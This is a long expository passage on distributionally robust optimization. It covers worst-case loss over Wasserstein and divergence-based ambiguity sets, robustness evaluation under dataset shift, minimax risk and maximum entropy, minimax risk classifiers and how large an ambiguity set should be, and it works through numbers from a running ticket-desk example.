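Worst-case loss = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_P₀[sup over z of (L(z) − λ d(z, Z₀))] }

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance. It is still the only number to choose outside the expectation, but each case needs its own search for the point where the loss minus the distance penalty is highest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, when the loss is the maximum of K concave functions, a finite convex program can construct distributions that approach the worst case. The program splits each sampled case into at most K parts and moves them separately. They recommend using these distributions for stress tests.

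The classifier's loss jumps from 0 to 1 at its decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite if inputs can vary continuously. The simple bound is then useless, but the general dual still works. The worst distribution comes from moving the correctly classified cases that are closest to being misclassified. Suppose each is 0.2 units from the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong. A radius of 0.05 then allows a quarter of all cases to become errors, which raises the worst-case error to 35%. If only labels can change, and changing one costs one unit, the worst-case error at the same radius is 15%.

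At p = ∞, each case moves to the point within the radius where the loss is highest. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is the average of these local maxima, even if the loss is not Lipschitz. Adversarial training of neural networks uses the same quantity. If every correctly classified case must move 0.2 units to be misclassified, a radius of 0.05 leaves the classifier's error rate at 10%.

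An analyst can use the worst-case distribution to help judge whether a set is reasonable. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst-case distributions for Wasserstein distance and Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The Burg distribution was asymmetric and had gaps in its range, and the paper describes the Wasserstein distribution as more realistic. One test can't establish this in general, and the single remote outlier described above is not very realistic either.

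### Why equal radii are not comparable

A total variation radius is a fraction of cases, while a chi-squared radius is an average squared relative change in probability. A Wasserstein radius is in whatever units the analyst uses for distance. Sets with the same numerical radius can therefore allow very different shifts, and there is no fixed conversion between their radii. The table shows the worst-case error for the invented classifier and for a better one with 1% error.

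| Ambiguity set | Worst-case error at 0.05, starting from 10% | Setting at which 10% becomes 15% | Worst-case error at 0.05, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 14.5% | 0.056 | 5.95% |
| Total variation ball | 15.0% | 0.050 | 6.0% |
| Chi-squared ball | 16.7% | 0.028 | 3.2% |
| KL ball | 20.7% | 0.012 | 5.5% |

Of the three balls, total variation gives the lowest worst-case error for the classifier with 10% error and the highest for the one with 1% error. It adds five percentage points in both cases because the increase, unlike under the two divergences, doesn't depend on how rare errors were.

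Definitions also vary between authors. Gotoh and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half the one used here, so their radius of 0.025 matches 0.05 in the table. They define total variation as twice the distance used here, so their radius of 0.10 also matches 0.05.

General inequalities can convert one radius into another, but the resulting bounds are less precise. Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL ball of radius 0.05 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.158. For the first classifier, the larger ball gives a valid bound of 25.8%, about five points above the worst case over the KL ball itself. It is better to choose the set first and then translate its radius into actual changes, such as how much more common errors could become.

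### Worst-case sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues define worst-case sensitivity, which measures how fast the worst-case loss rises as the set begins to grow. It is the limit, as the radius goes to zero, of the rise divided by the radius, or by the square root of the radius for smooth divergences such as KL and chi-squared. The next table converts their results to the definitions used here. All means, standard deviations and extremes are under P₀.

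| Ambiguity set | Approximate rise in worst-case loss | For the 10% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball, radius r | √(2r) × standard deviation of losses | 0.42√r |
| Chi-squared ball, radius r | √r × standard deviation of losses | 0.30√r |
| Total variation ball, radius r | r × (highest loss − lowest loss) | r |
| Contamination, fraction ε | ε × (highest loss − mean loss) | 0.9ε |
| Density-ratio cap of 1 + ε | ε × (mean loss − lowest loss) | 0.1ε |
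| Wasserstein ball, p = 1, radius r | r × steepest rise in loss from any reference case | depends on the distance |

Because of the square root, even small KL and chi-squared radii can matter. A KL radius of 0.0005 raises the classifier's worst-case error by about one percentage point, and quadrupling the radius roughly doubles that increase. At a radius of 0.05, the approximation gives a worst-case error of 19.5%, but the exact value is 20.7%, so the approximation can't replace the exact formula when a guarantee is needed.

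Sensitivity measures the spread of losses because reweighting cases can't change the average if every case has the same loss. When some cases have much higher losses than others, a small change in how often they occur changes the average a lot. Gotoh and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that sensitivity has the defining properties of a generalized measure of deviation. It is zero only for a constant loss, it doubles when every loss doubles, and adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change it.

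At the ticket desk, two predictions can have the same average loss but differ in how much their loss varies between tickets. If the share of specialist tickets is 0.30, predicting 0.10 and predicting 0.50 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.25. The first prediction has a loss of 0.81 on a specialist ticket and 0.01 on any other, while the second always has a loss of 0.25. In a total variation ball of radius 0.10, the worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.33 for the first prediction and still 0.25 for the second. Low sensitivity to the share doesn't by itself make a model good, though. If the share is 0.20, the first prediction has an expected loss of 0.17, which is lower than the second's 0.25.

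The worst-case increase over the mean loss also depends on the type of spread in the losses. Under a density-ratio cap just above 1, the increase depends only on how far the lowest losses fall below the mean, because the worst distribution first removes those lowest-loss cases and spreads their probability evenly over the rest. Under contamination, it depends on the distance from the mean up to the highest loss. Gotoh and colleagues warn that reducing one measure of spread can increase another, so a decision may be robust for one set and fragile for another.

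The Wasserstein measure also depends on the loss at points outside the data. A model can have the same loss on every observed case and still be sensitive if its loss rises steeply near those cases. In an inventory problem, Gotoh and colleagues find that this sensitivity is the same for every order quantity between the lowest and highest observed demand, so the buyer can't use it to choose among those quantities.

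### Estimating the worst case for shifts in chosen variables

For a joint set, an analyst can apply the formulas above to the observed losses. Estimating CVaR, for example, only requires sorting the losses and averaging the largest ones. The worst-case loss is harder to estimate for shifts in chosen variables, because the formulas use the expected loss for each kind of case, and a dataset contains only one observed loss per case.

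Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from chosen attributes, and the rest to estimate the average loss over the worst group. Errors in the second model would bias a simple average of its predictions, so they add a correction based on the difference between actual and predicted losses in that group. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, even if the second model's error shrinks only at the slower rate of n^(−1/3).

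In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) allow some variables to shift while others keep their distribution. Suppose a hospital starts ordering a blood test more often but its patient population stays the same. The analyst lists the test order as mutable and the patients' demographics and disease status as immutable. The method then looks for the subgroup of a given size with the highest expected loss in which the immutable variables have the same distribution as in the full dataset. This in effect reweights the existing cases, so it can't estimate the loss in situations that never occur in the data. Records from an emergency department, for example, are of little use for estimating the loss in intensive care.

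The main experiment used a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients. The hospital ordered one medical test for 11% of patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In a worst-case subgroup containing 39% of the evaluation data, the rate was also 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on this subgroup was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

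This is encouraging, but the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subgroup size, so they didn't predict the size of the shift in advance. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues argue that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues doesn't remove the bias as claimed and that the proof contains important errors. If they are right, the confidence intervals may be unreliable, and one successful match between two hospitals can't show that they are reliable. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that evaluating small subgroups requires large datasets. The models used for estimation may also underestimate high losses in rare cases, which would make the estimated worst case too low.

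### Approximating parametric shifts

The worst-case subgroup may represent an absurd policy. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) give an example of a hospital that tests about 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the subgroup can be smaller than 27% of all patients, the worst case is one in which the hospital tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead describe a shift by a few parameters δ, such as changes in the log-odds of testing for healthy and sick patients, and limit the size of δ.

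One way to estimate the loss after such a shift is to reweight each observed loss by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Large ratios make the estimate noisy, and finding the worst δ is generally a hard optimization problem. Thams and colleagues use a second-order approximation:

E_δ[L] ≈ E₀[L] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at δ = 0. Both can be estimated from the original data without probability ratios. For a simple shift in the log-odds of a yes-or-no variable, g is the average covariance between that variable and the loss, given the variables it depends on. Because the approximation is quadratic, efficient algorithms can find the worst δ within a given distance of zero.

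The approximation is accurate only for small shifts. Suppose half of the invented classifier's cases have an attribute, and its error rate is 15% with the attribute and 5% without it. Then g is 0.025 and H is zero. Raising the log-odds of the attribute by 1 gives an approximate error rate of 12.5%, close to the exact 12.3%. Raising them by 4 gives an approximate rate of 20%, but the exact rate is 14.8% and can never exceed 15%.

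Thams and colleagues compared the second-order method with reweighting on a classifier that predicted gender from synthetic images of faces. Because they generated the images, they could create new ones after each shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts had 31 parameters, which governed attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Over 100 validation sets, the second-order method found shifts that lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for reweighting. It found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took an average of 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for reweighting.

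The two methods were about equally accurate when both evaluated the shifts found by the second-order method. Reweighting did badly when it also had to choose the shift, estimating an average accuracy of 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search overfitted, choosing shifts that looked harmful because of noise in the estimates. This can happen whenever an analyst maximizes a noisy estimate, so it is safer to check the selected shift on separate data.

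Unlike real photographs, the synthetic images also guaranteed that the attributes were all known and that the way they produced an image never changed. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly cover cases where the images change but their attributes stay the same, such as when a new camera is used. In those cases, a low estimated worst-case loss could give false confidence.

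## Minimax risk, and what makes a bound tight

A model can have a high worst-case loss because it is poor or because the ambiguity set is hard for every model. The ticket desk's current model has a worst-case Brier loss of 0.33. To find out how much a new model could reduce that loss, the desk needs the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case loss any model can reach.

### A game against the data

Grünwald and Dawid treat the problem as a game between a modeller, who chooses f, and an adversary, who chooses P from U. The modeller then incurs risk R(P, f). The adversary is hypothetical, but a bound that holds for every P in U must also hold for the P an adversary would pick.

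If the modeller moves first, the adversary picks the worst distribution for that model, so the best the modeller can achieve is the minimax risk. If the adversary moves first, the modeller sees P and achieves its Bayes risk H(P), so the adversary picks the distribution with the largest Bayes risk. Moving second is never a disadvantage:

sup { H(P) : P in U } ≤ minimax risk

For any P in U and any model f, H(P) ≤ R(P, f) ≤ the worst-case loss of f. The Bayes risk of any distribution in U is therefore a lower bound on the minimax risk, and the worst-case loss of any model is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal for some distribution and model, their shared value is the minimax risk.

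This is easy to do for the tickets. If the share θ is 0.40, no constant prediction has an expected Brier loss below 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Predicting 0.40 gives an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.2θ, which is at most 0.24 when θ lies between 0.20 and 0.40. The minimax risk is therefore 0.24 and the minimax prediction is 0.40, at the end of the range rather than in the middle. Of the current model's worst-case loss of 0.33, a different constant can remove 0.09 and no more. (Playing the game for gains instead of losses leads to a different prediction.)

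With 0-1 loss, the current model always answers "no", which is wrong for at most 40% of tickets. The Bayes risk at θ = 0.40 is also 0.40, so the current model is already minimax, and no other constant rule has a lower worst-case error.

### When the order of moves does not matter

In the ticket example the floor and the ceiling met. They do so much more generally, and a short argument explains why. Let P* be the distribution in U with the largest Bayes risk, and f* the best model for P*. Take any other P in U and mix a little of it into P*:

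P_t = (1 − t)P* + tP

Let f_t be the best model for this mixture. Because expected loss is linear in the distribution,

H(P_t) = (1 − t)R(P*, f_t) + tR(P, f_t) ≥ (1 − t)H(P*) + tR(P, f_t)

If U is convex, it contains P_t, so H(P_t) can't exceed H(P*). Substituting this and dividing by t gives R(P, f_t) ≤ H(P*). If f_t and its expected loss under P approach those of f* as t shrinks to zero, then R(P, f*) ≤ H(P*). This holds for every P in U, so the worst-case loss of f* is no higher than H(P*), and the floor meets the ceiling:

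Minimax risk = sup { H(P) : P in U }

The best model for the hardest distribution is then also a minimax model. Game theorists call the pair (P*, f*) a saddle point, because neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

Each premise matters. Without convexity the equality can fail, as it did for the set containing only the shares 0.20 and 0.80.

The argument also assumes that some P* attains the largest Bayes risk. If the desk knew that θ was strictly below 0.40, no share would be the hardest, although both sides of the equation would still be 0.24. Including θ = 0.40 in the set solves this problem.

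The assumption that f_t settles down to f* fails for 0-1 loss. Suppose θ can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. The largest Bayes risk is 0.50, at θ = 0.50, but the best answer jumps from "no" to "yes" there, and either answer has a worst-case error of 0.70. Tossing a fair coin for each ticket gives an error of 0.50 whatever θ is, so the lowest worst-case error equals the largest Bayes risk only if answers can be randomized. Grünwald and Dawid point out that finding P* may not help here. Every mixture of "yes" and "no" is optimal when θ = 0.50, but only the fair coin is minimax over all θ from 0 to 1.

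If there are finitely many possible cases and the loss is bounded, the equality holds whenever U is closed and convex and the modeller can randomize. This is a variant of von Neumann's 1928 theorem. With infinitely many cases, the equality can fail. Suppose the desk must set a limit on ticket length, the loss is 1 if a ticket exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and U contains every distribution of lengths. A modeller who knows P can set the limit high enough to make the expected loss as small as desired, so every Bayes risk is zero. But if the modeller must set the limit first, the adversary can always choose longer tickets, so the minimax risk is 1.

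One of Grünwald and Dawid's theorems excludes such cases by requiring U to be "tight", meaning that for any ε > 0, a single compact region has probability above 1 − ε under every member of U. The theorem also requires the loss to be bounded above, which generally rules out log loss. For log loss, they offer other theorems based on the continuity of the loss or the smoothness of H.

### Maximum entropy

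For log loss, H(P) is the Shannon entropy, −Σ P(z) ln P(z). The equality then means that reporting the highest-entropy distribution in U gives the lowest possible worst-case log loss. Grünwald and Dawid trace this result to Topsøe in 1979. Choosing the maximum-entropy distribution was already common, but its justification was disputed.

The proof is especially simple if U contains every distribution with a given average of some features g(z). Under mild conditions, the distribution of maximum entropy has the form

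P*(z) = exp(−a − b·g(z))

so its log loss on case z is a + b·g(z). Every P in U has the same average of g, so the forecast P* has the same expected loss under all of them, and that loss is H(P*). Any other forecast has a higher expected loss under P* itself, because log loss is proper, and so has a higher worst-case loss.

Suppose each ticket needs zero, one or two specialists, and the desk knows only that the average is 0.5. The maximum-entropy distribution gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Their log losses are 0.484, 1.318 and 2.152, which rise in equal steps. The expected loss is 0.90 whether half the tickets need no specialist and half need one, or three quarters need none and a quarter need two. A forecaster who assumed the first pattern, and so gave two specialists a probability of zero, would have an infinite loss under the second.

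Grünwald and Dawid take no position for or against maximum entropy. They caution that minimax methods have problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The mathematical result also depends on the loss. For Brier loss, the forecaster should maximize θ(1 − θ), or its equivalent for more outcomes, which can give a different forecast from maximizing entropy.

### Three meanings of "tight"

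Researchers call a bound tight for at least three different reasons, apart from the technical use for sets of distributions above.

Sometimes "tight" means that a distribution in U attains the bound or comes arbitrarily close to it. The current ticket model's worst-case loss of 0.33 is tight in this sense, because the model has exactly that expected loss at θ = 0.40. A lower figure would be wrong for at least one plausible share.

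They can also mean that no learning method could guarantee less. The figure of 0.33 is not tight in this sense, because predicting 0.40 guarantees 0.24, the lowest loss any constant prediction can guarantee. Such a claim always depends on what the method may use. If the desk labels some new tickets and narrows the range to between 0.20 and 0.25, the minimax risk falls to 0.1875.

In experimental papers, "tight" often means that the bound is close to the loss on test data. An exact worst-case bound can fail this test. If the true share is 0.22, the current model's expected loss is about 0.19, well below the exact worst case of 0.33. A bound can also be close to the test loss but invalid, for example if it is slightly below that loss.

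### How minimax risk classifiers work

*Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) introduced classifiers that directly minimize the worst-case error rate. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2023) extended the theory to infinite sets of inputs and developed faster training methods.

The user first chooses features Φ_i(x, y) of an input and its label. One feature might be 1 if a ticket contains the word "error" and needs a specialist, and 0 otherwise. The training data give an estimate τ_i of each feature's average, and the user sets a margin λ_i for the error in that estimate. The ambiguity set is a moment set:

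U = { P : |E_P[Φ_i(x, y)] − τ_i| ≤ λ_i for every i }

The classifier may randomize. Let h(y | x) be the probability that it gives label y to input x, so its expected error on the pair (x, y) is 1 − h(y | x). For any list of weights μ, adding and subtracting the average of μ·Φ gives

R(P, h) = 1 − E_P[μ·Φ] + E_P[μ·Φ − h(y | x)]

≤ 1 − μ·τ + Σ λ_i|μ_i| + max over x, y of { μ·Φ(x, y) − h(y | x) }

The second line no longer depends on P, so it is an upper bound on the error over the whole set. Under mild conditions, its minimum over μ equals the worst-case error of h. A similar problem gives the lowest error h could have on U. The method therefore gives upper and lower bounds on the error of any classifier, including one trained in some other way.

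Training chooses h and μ together. Call the last term φ. The classifier has to satisfy h(y | x) ≥ μ·Φ(x, y) − φ for every label, and its probabilities for each input must sum to 1. This is possible only if, for every input and every non-empty set C of labels, the right-hand sides for the labels in C sum to at most 1. The smallest φ that works is

φ(μ) = max over x and C of [Σ_{y in C} μ·Φ(x, y) − 1] / |C|

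where |C| is the number of labels in C. Training then means minimizing

1 − μ·τ + φ(μ) + Σ λ_i|μ_i|

over μ. The problem is convex, and the minimum is the minimax risk, so the upper bound for the trained classifier costs nothing extra. The lower bound takes one more optimization. The last term penalizes weights on features whose averages are poorly known, and it often sets many weights to zero.

We can check this by hand for the ticket desk. With y as the only feature, τ = 0.30 and λ = 0.10, the objective reaches its minimum of 0.40 at μ = −1. The resulting classifier always answers "no", and its lower bound is 0.20. Both values are exact because the classifier's error rate equals the share θ.

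Earlier methods for minimizing worst-case 0-1 loss also limited feature averages, but they required the distribution of inputs to match that of the training sample. Mazuelas and colleagues object that such a set generally can't contain the true distribution when the sample is finite, so its worst case is not a bound on the true error. Their own set doesn't fix the distribution of inputs.

Users may prefer a deterministic classifier that always picks the label with the highest probability. When that label is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the randomized classifier has an error of at least one half on the same case. The deterministic classifier's error is therefore at most twice the randomized one's. This guarantee is weak, but users can get a stronger one by calculating the upper bound for the deterministic classifier directly.

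### Reported bounds and test errors

In their 2020 experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues calculated both bounds from all the data and estimated the error by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, ten times.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Estimated error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Haberman | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
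| Indian liver | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Glass | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

All six estimates lie within the bounds, and five of the intervals are narrow. But the experiments used a margin of 0.25/√n for each feature average, where n is the number of training cases. For about 200 features that are each 0 or 1, the paper's theorem requires a margin of about 2.1/√n for 95% confidence that U contains the true distribution. The bounds of the narrow intervals were therefore close to the observed error, but the theorem does not guarantee them with 95% confidence.

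In the later experiments by Mazuelas and colleagues, the bound differed from the error by around 0.05 for the randomized classifier and 0.1 for the deterministic one. On ten datasets, the deterministic classifier's error was within one percentage point of that of a standard classifier, a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, so minimizing the worst case neither lowered nor raised accuracy much there.

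Small samples make it harder to compare a bound with the true error. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions*, tested 13 datasets with at least 2,000 variables each, 12 of them with fewer than 260 cases. On four datasets, the supposed upper bound was below the cross-validated error. The largest gap was for GLIOMA, a set of only 50 cases, with a bound of 0.18 and an estimated error of 0.38. That estimate has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the true error might be lower, but a user still couldn't safely treat 0.18 as a ceiling.

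All these tests drew training and test cases from the same dataset, so they show how well the bounds handle sampling error but don't test them against changes in the data after deployment.

### Training on large datasets

The formula for φ(μ) contains a maximum over sets of labels. A problem with 10 labels has 1,023 such sets for each training case, and a problem with 100 labels has about 10³⁰. The algorithm in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) avoids listing them all. It solves a small problem with only some of the constraints and features, looks for important ones it left out, adds them and repeats.

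The search for a violated constraint is fast because, among all sets with the same number of labels, the one with the highest scores is always the worst. The algorithm sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time until the value stops rising. On MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits, this method cut training time from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. On CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, training took 27 hours, while the earlier method couldn't finish within the available time and memory.

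The paper also reports worst-case and test errors for 14 datasets, including these six:

| Dataset | Labels | Worst-case error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Satellite | 6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The worst-case error was above the test error on all 14 datasets, but often far above it. On MNIST it was about eight times as high. The optimization may have found the minimax risk almost exactly, so the gap probably comes from the set of distributions. Many distributions can have nearly the same feature averages as the handwritten digits but labels that are much harder to predict.

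These figures are hard to use as guarantees for two reasons. First, Bondugula and colleagues describe a classifier that picks the highest-scoring label, but the minimax risk applies to the randomized version. Applying the factor of two for the classifier they describe would turn 0.41 into a guarantee of only 0.82. Second, stopping the algorithm early can leave out constraints, which can make the reported worst-case error too low by up to the largest remaining violation. The experiments used a threshold of 0.01 for adding constraints. Early stopping can also leave out features, and the reported error can then be too high because fewer known averages leave a larger ambiguity set.

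### A lower bound from two distributions

Some errors are unavoidable whatever the training method. Suppose U contains two distributions, P₁ and P₂, that would produce identical training data and give each input the same probability after deployment. But on some region A of inputs with probability η, the correct label is always 1 under P₁ and always 0 under P₂.

The training data can't distinguish the two cases, so any method produces the same classifier, or the same random choice of classifiers, in both. Let h(x) be the probability that it predicts 1 for input x. Then

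error on A under P₁ = η × average of (1 − h(x)) over A

error on A under P₂ = η × average of h(x) over A

The two errors sum to η, so the larger is at least η/2. Every method therefore has a worst-case error of at least η/2. If the labels outside A are easy to predict, a classifier that tosses a coin inside A attains this bound, so the bound can't be raised. For probability forecasts, the same argument gives lower bounds of η/4 for Brier loss and η ln 2 for log loss, and predicting 0.50 on A attains both.

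The game between modeller and adversary gives the same lower bound. An equal mixture of P₁ and P₂ has evenly split labels on A, so its Bayes risk is at least η/2.

Suppose a new product will account for 20% of next month's tickets, and the desk's records contain none about it. If either all or none of those tickets could need a specialist, every method has a worst-case error of at least 10%. No number of old tickets or unlabelled tickets about the new product would lower that bound. One labelled ticket about the new product would show which case is true. If the two possibilities were less extreme, the desk would need more labels, but they would still have to come from the new product.

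The bound weakens gradually as the training data give more evidence about which distribution is true. If the distributions of the whole training dataset under P₁ and P₂ are a total variation distance δ apart, the worst-case error is at least η(1 − δ)/2.

### How much data robust training needs

Even when the training data comes from the reference distribution P₀, it may contain too few examples of something that could become common. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2021) study balls based on a family of divergences with an exponent k greater than 1. Chi-squared corresponds to k = 2, up to a constant factor, and KL is the limit as k approaches 1.

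In the hardest problems, the gap between a trained model's worst-case loss and the minimax risk provably shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2) if k is at least 2, and no faster than n^(−(k−1)/k) if k is between 1 and 2. At these rates, halving the gap takes about four times as much data when k = 2 and 32 times as much when k = 1.25.

Rare events explain the slower rate. A type of case with probability 1/n is missing from about 37% of samples of size n. With 10,000 training cases, a chi-squared ball of radius 1 lets such a type grow from 0.01% of cases to about 1%. Divergences with a smaller k allow rare types to grow even more, so the adversary can exploit cases that are probably missing from the training data. A larger ambiguity set protects against more shifts, but a method may need far more data to achieve that protection.

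### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise a more basic objection to divergence balls. If the adversary can reweight individual pairs (x, y), the worst-case error under 0-1 loss depends only on the ordinary error rate, because only the total probability of the errors matters.

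Lowering a classifier's average error on the reference data never raises its worst-case error. The classifier with the lowest average error is therefore also a minimax classifier, and robust training cannot find one with a lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues extend this result to many of the smooth losses used to train classifiers, provided the model is flexible enough.

The ticket desk example shows where the objection applies. With a reference share of 0.30 and a KL ball that extends to 0.40, minimizing the worst-case Brier loss changes the prediction from 0.30 to 0.40. This changes the forecast for a desk that uses the probability itself, but a desk that only needs a yes or no gets "no" from either prediction.

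Their remedy is to restrict the adversary to mixtures of known groups, so that only the sizes of the groups can change. Suppose group A makes up 90% of cases and group B the other 10%, and the analyst can choose between two classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on A | Error on B | Average error now | Error if B grows to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Second | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

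Reweighting individual cases always favours the first classifier, because its average error is lower. If the groups can change size, the second is better once group B exceeds about 12% of cases. The choice of groups then matters a great deal, because a set that only lets group sizes change offers no protection against changes within a group.

Group-robust training can also fail because a large neural network fits its training data too closely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found that when a network has almost no training error on any group, the robust method has almost nothing to correct, even though error on new cases from the worst group may still be high. Combining group-robust training with stronger regularization, which limits how closely the network fits the data, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points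 on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy remained high.

The minimax objective may not be responsible for the improvement in worst-group accuracy. In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared minimax methods with ordinary training on data with equal-sized groups or classes. Balancing did about as well and trained faster. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. A team that has group labels for a validation set could therefore try balanced data and measure the error on each group before adopting a more complicated method.

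## How large the set should be, and what happens when it misses the truth

The upper bounds on expected loss described so far are guaranteed only if the true distribution belongs to the ambiguity set. A larger set is more likely to contain it, but usually has a higher worst-case loss. Analysts often draw a sample and use it to choose a set that will contain the true distribution with a stated probability, called the coverage, such as 95%.

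### The ticket desk's interval

Suppose the ticket desk labels 200 recent tickets and finds that 60 needed a specialist, a share of 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expectation:

Probability that |sample share − θ| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/400), or about 0.096. The interval is 0.30 ± 0.096, roughly the range from 0.20 to 0.40 used in the earlier calculations. The 95% means that if the desk drew many samples of 200 tickets and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain θ. The desk would need 800 labelled tickets to halve the margin.

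Hoeffding's margin depends only on the sample size and the range of the values. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, warn that it can be too cautious, especially for small samples, and prefer a sharper bound that uses the sorted observations. For a yes-or-no outcome, the desk could use the exact binomial interval, which runs from about 0.24 to 0.37. This lowers the current model's worst-case Brier loss from 0.33 to about 0.305 without weakening the guarantee. Simply choosing a smaller margin would also lower the worst-case loss but weaken the guarantee, as in the experiments on minimax risk classifiers.

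Both intervals assume that the labelled tickets are independent draws from the distribution the model will face. If the tickets came in 20 batches of ten, each about a single fault, only the batches would be independent, and Hoeffding's margin would grow from 0.096 to 0.30.

### Wasserstein balls in high dimensions

Covering a whole distribution over many variables is much harder than covering a single share. A Wasserstein ball around a sample contains the true distribution only if moving cases by no more than the ball's radius, on average, can turn one into the other. In d dimensions, n points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 are about n^(−1/d) apart. Most of a continuous distribution has to move about that far to reach the nearest sampled point, so for d above 2 the necessary radius shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d).

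With 10,000 points, n^(−1/d) is about 0.05 in three dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

The radius doesn't always have to be this large, because a bound can be valid even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution, as in Lam's result for KL balls. A sample differs from the true distribution in many small ways, but most of them barely affect the average of a smooth loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that a radius of order 1/√n can be enough whatever the dimension. With high probability, their bound holds for every model in a given class at once, so it also covers the model that training selects.

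The theorem requires independent samples from a bounded region and losses that are smooth functions of the data, which excludes 0-1 loss. It also excludes model classes containing models whose loss is flat, or arbitrarily close to flat, across the data. The radius includes constants that depend on the models and the unknown distribution, so the theorem gives the rate at which the radius can shrink but doesn't directly provide a value for it.

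The radius can also be too large. Once the ball allows every case to move to the point of highest loss, the worst-case loss equals that maximum and the data no longer affect it. Azizian and colleagues call the smallest radius at which this happens for some model the critical radius, and their theorem applies only below about half of it. For example, suppose there is one model, cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is highest at 1. The critical radius is then √(1/6), or about 0.41. (Their definition of distance halves the squared movements before averaging.)

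### The least conservative estimate

Many sets give valid bounds, so an analyst may want the set with the lowest bound. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2021) identifies that set under one definition of reliability. The paper covers every continuous rule that estimates expected loss from the observed frequencies of outcomes, whether or not the rule uses an ambiguity set. A rule "disappoints" if the true expected loss is higher than the estimate. The sample average disappoints about half the time, even in large samples, because it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

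Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), to first order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution is. They prove that the lowest estimate meeting this requirement is the worst-case loss over

U = { P : KL(P̂, P) ≤ r }

where P̂ is the distribution of the sample. Any rule that gives a lower estimate, even for a single set of observed frequencies, violates the requirement for some true distribution.

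The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which implies that a sample from P will resemble P̂ with probability roughly e^(−n KL(P̂, P)). If a distribution is inside the ball, it would produce the observed frequencies more often than disappointments are allowed to occur, so the estimate must be at least the expected loss under that distribution. Distributions outside the ball would produce those frequencies so rarely that the estimate doesn't have to account for them.

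This is the swapped version of the KL ball, with the sample as the first argument, so it allows for outcomes that haven't occurred yet. A kind of case absent from the sample can make up as much as 1 − e^(−r) of the total, or 4.9% at a radius of 0.05. The worst-case loss is again a minimum over one number:

min over a ≥ highest possible loss of { a − e^(−r) × geometric mean of (a − L) }

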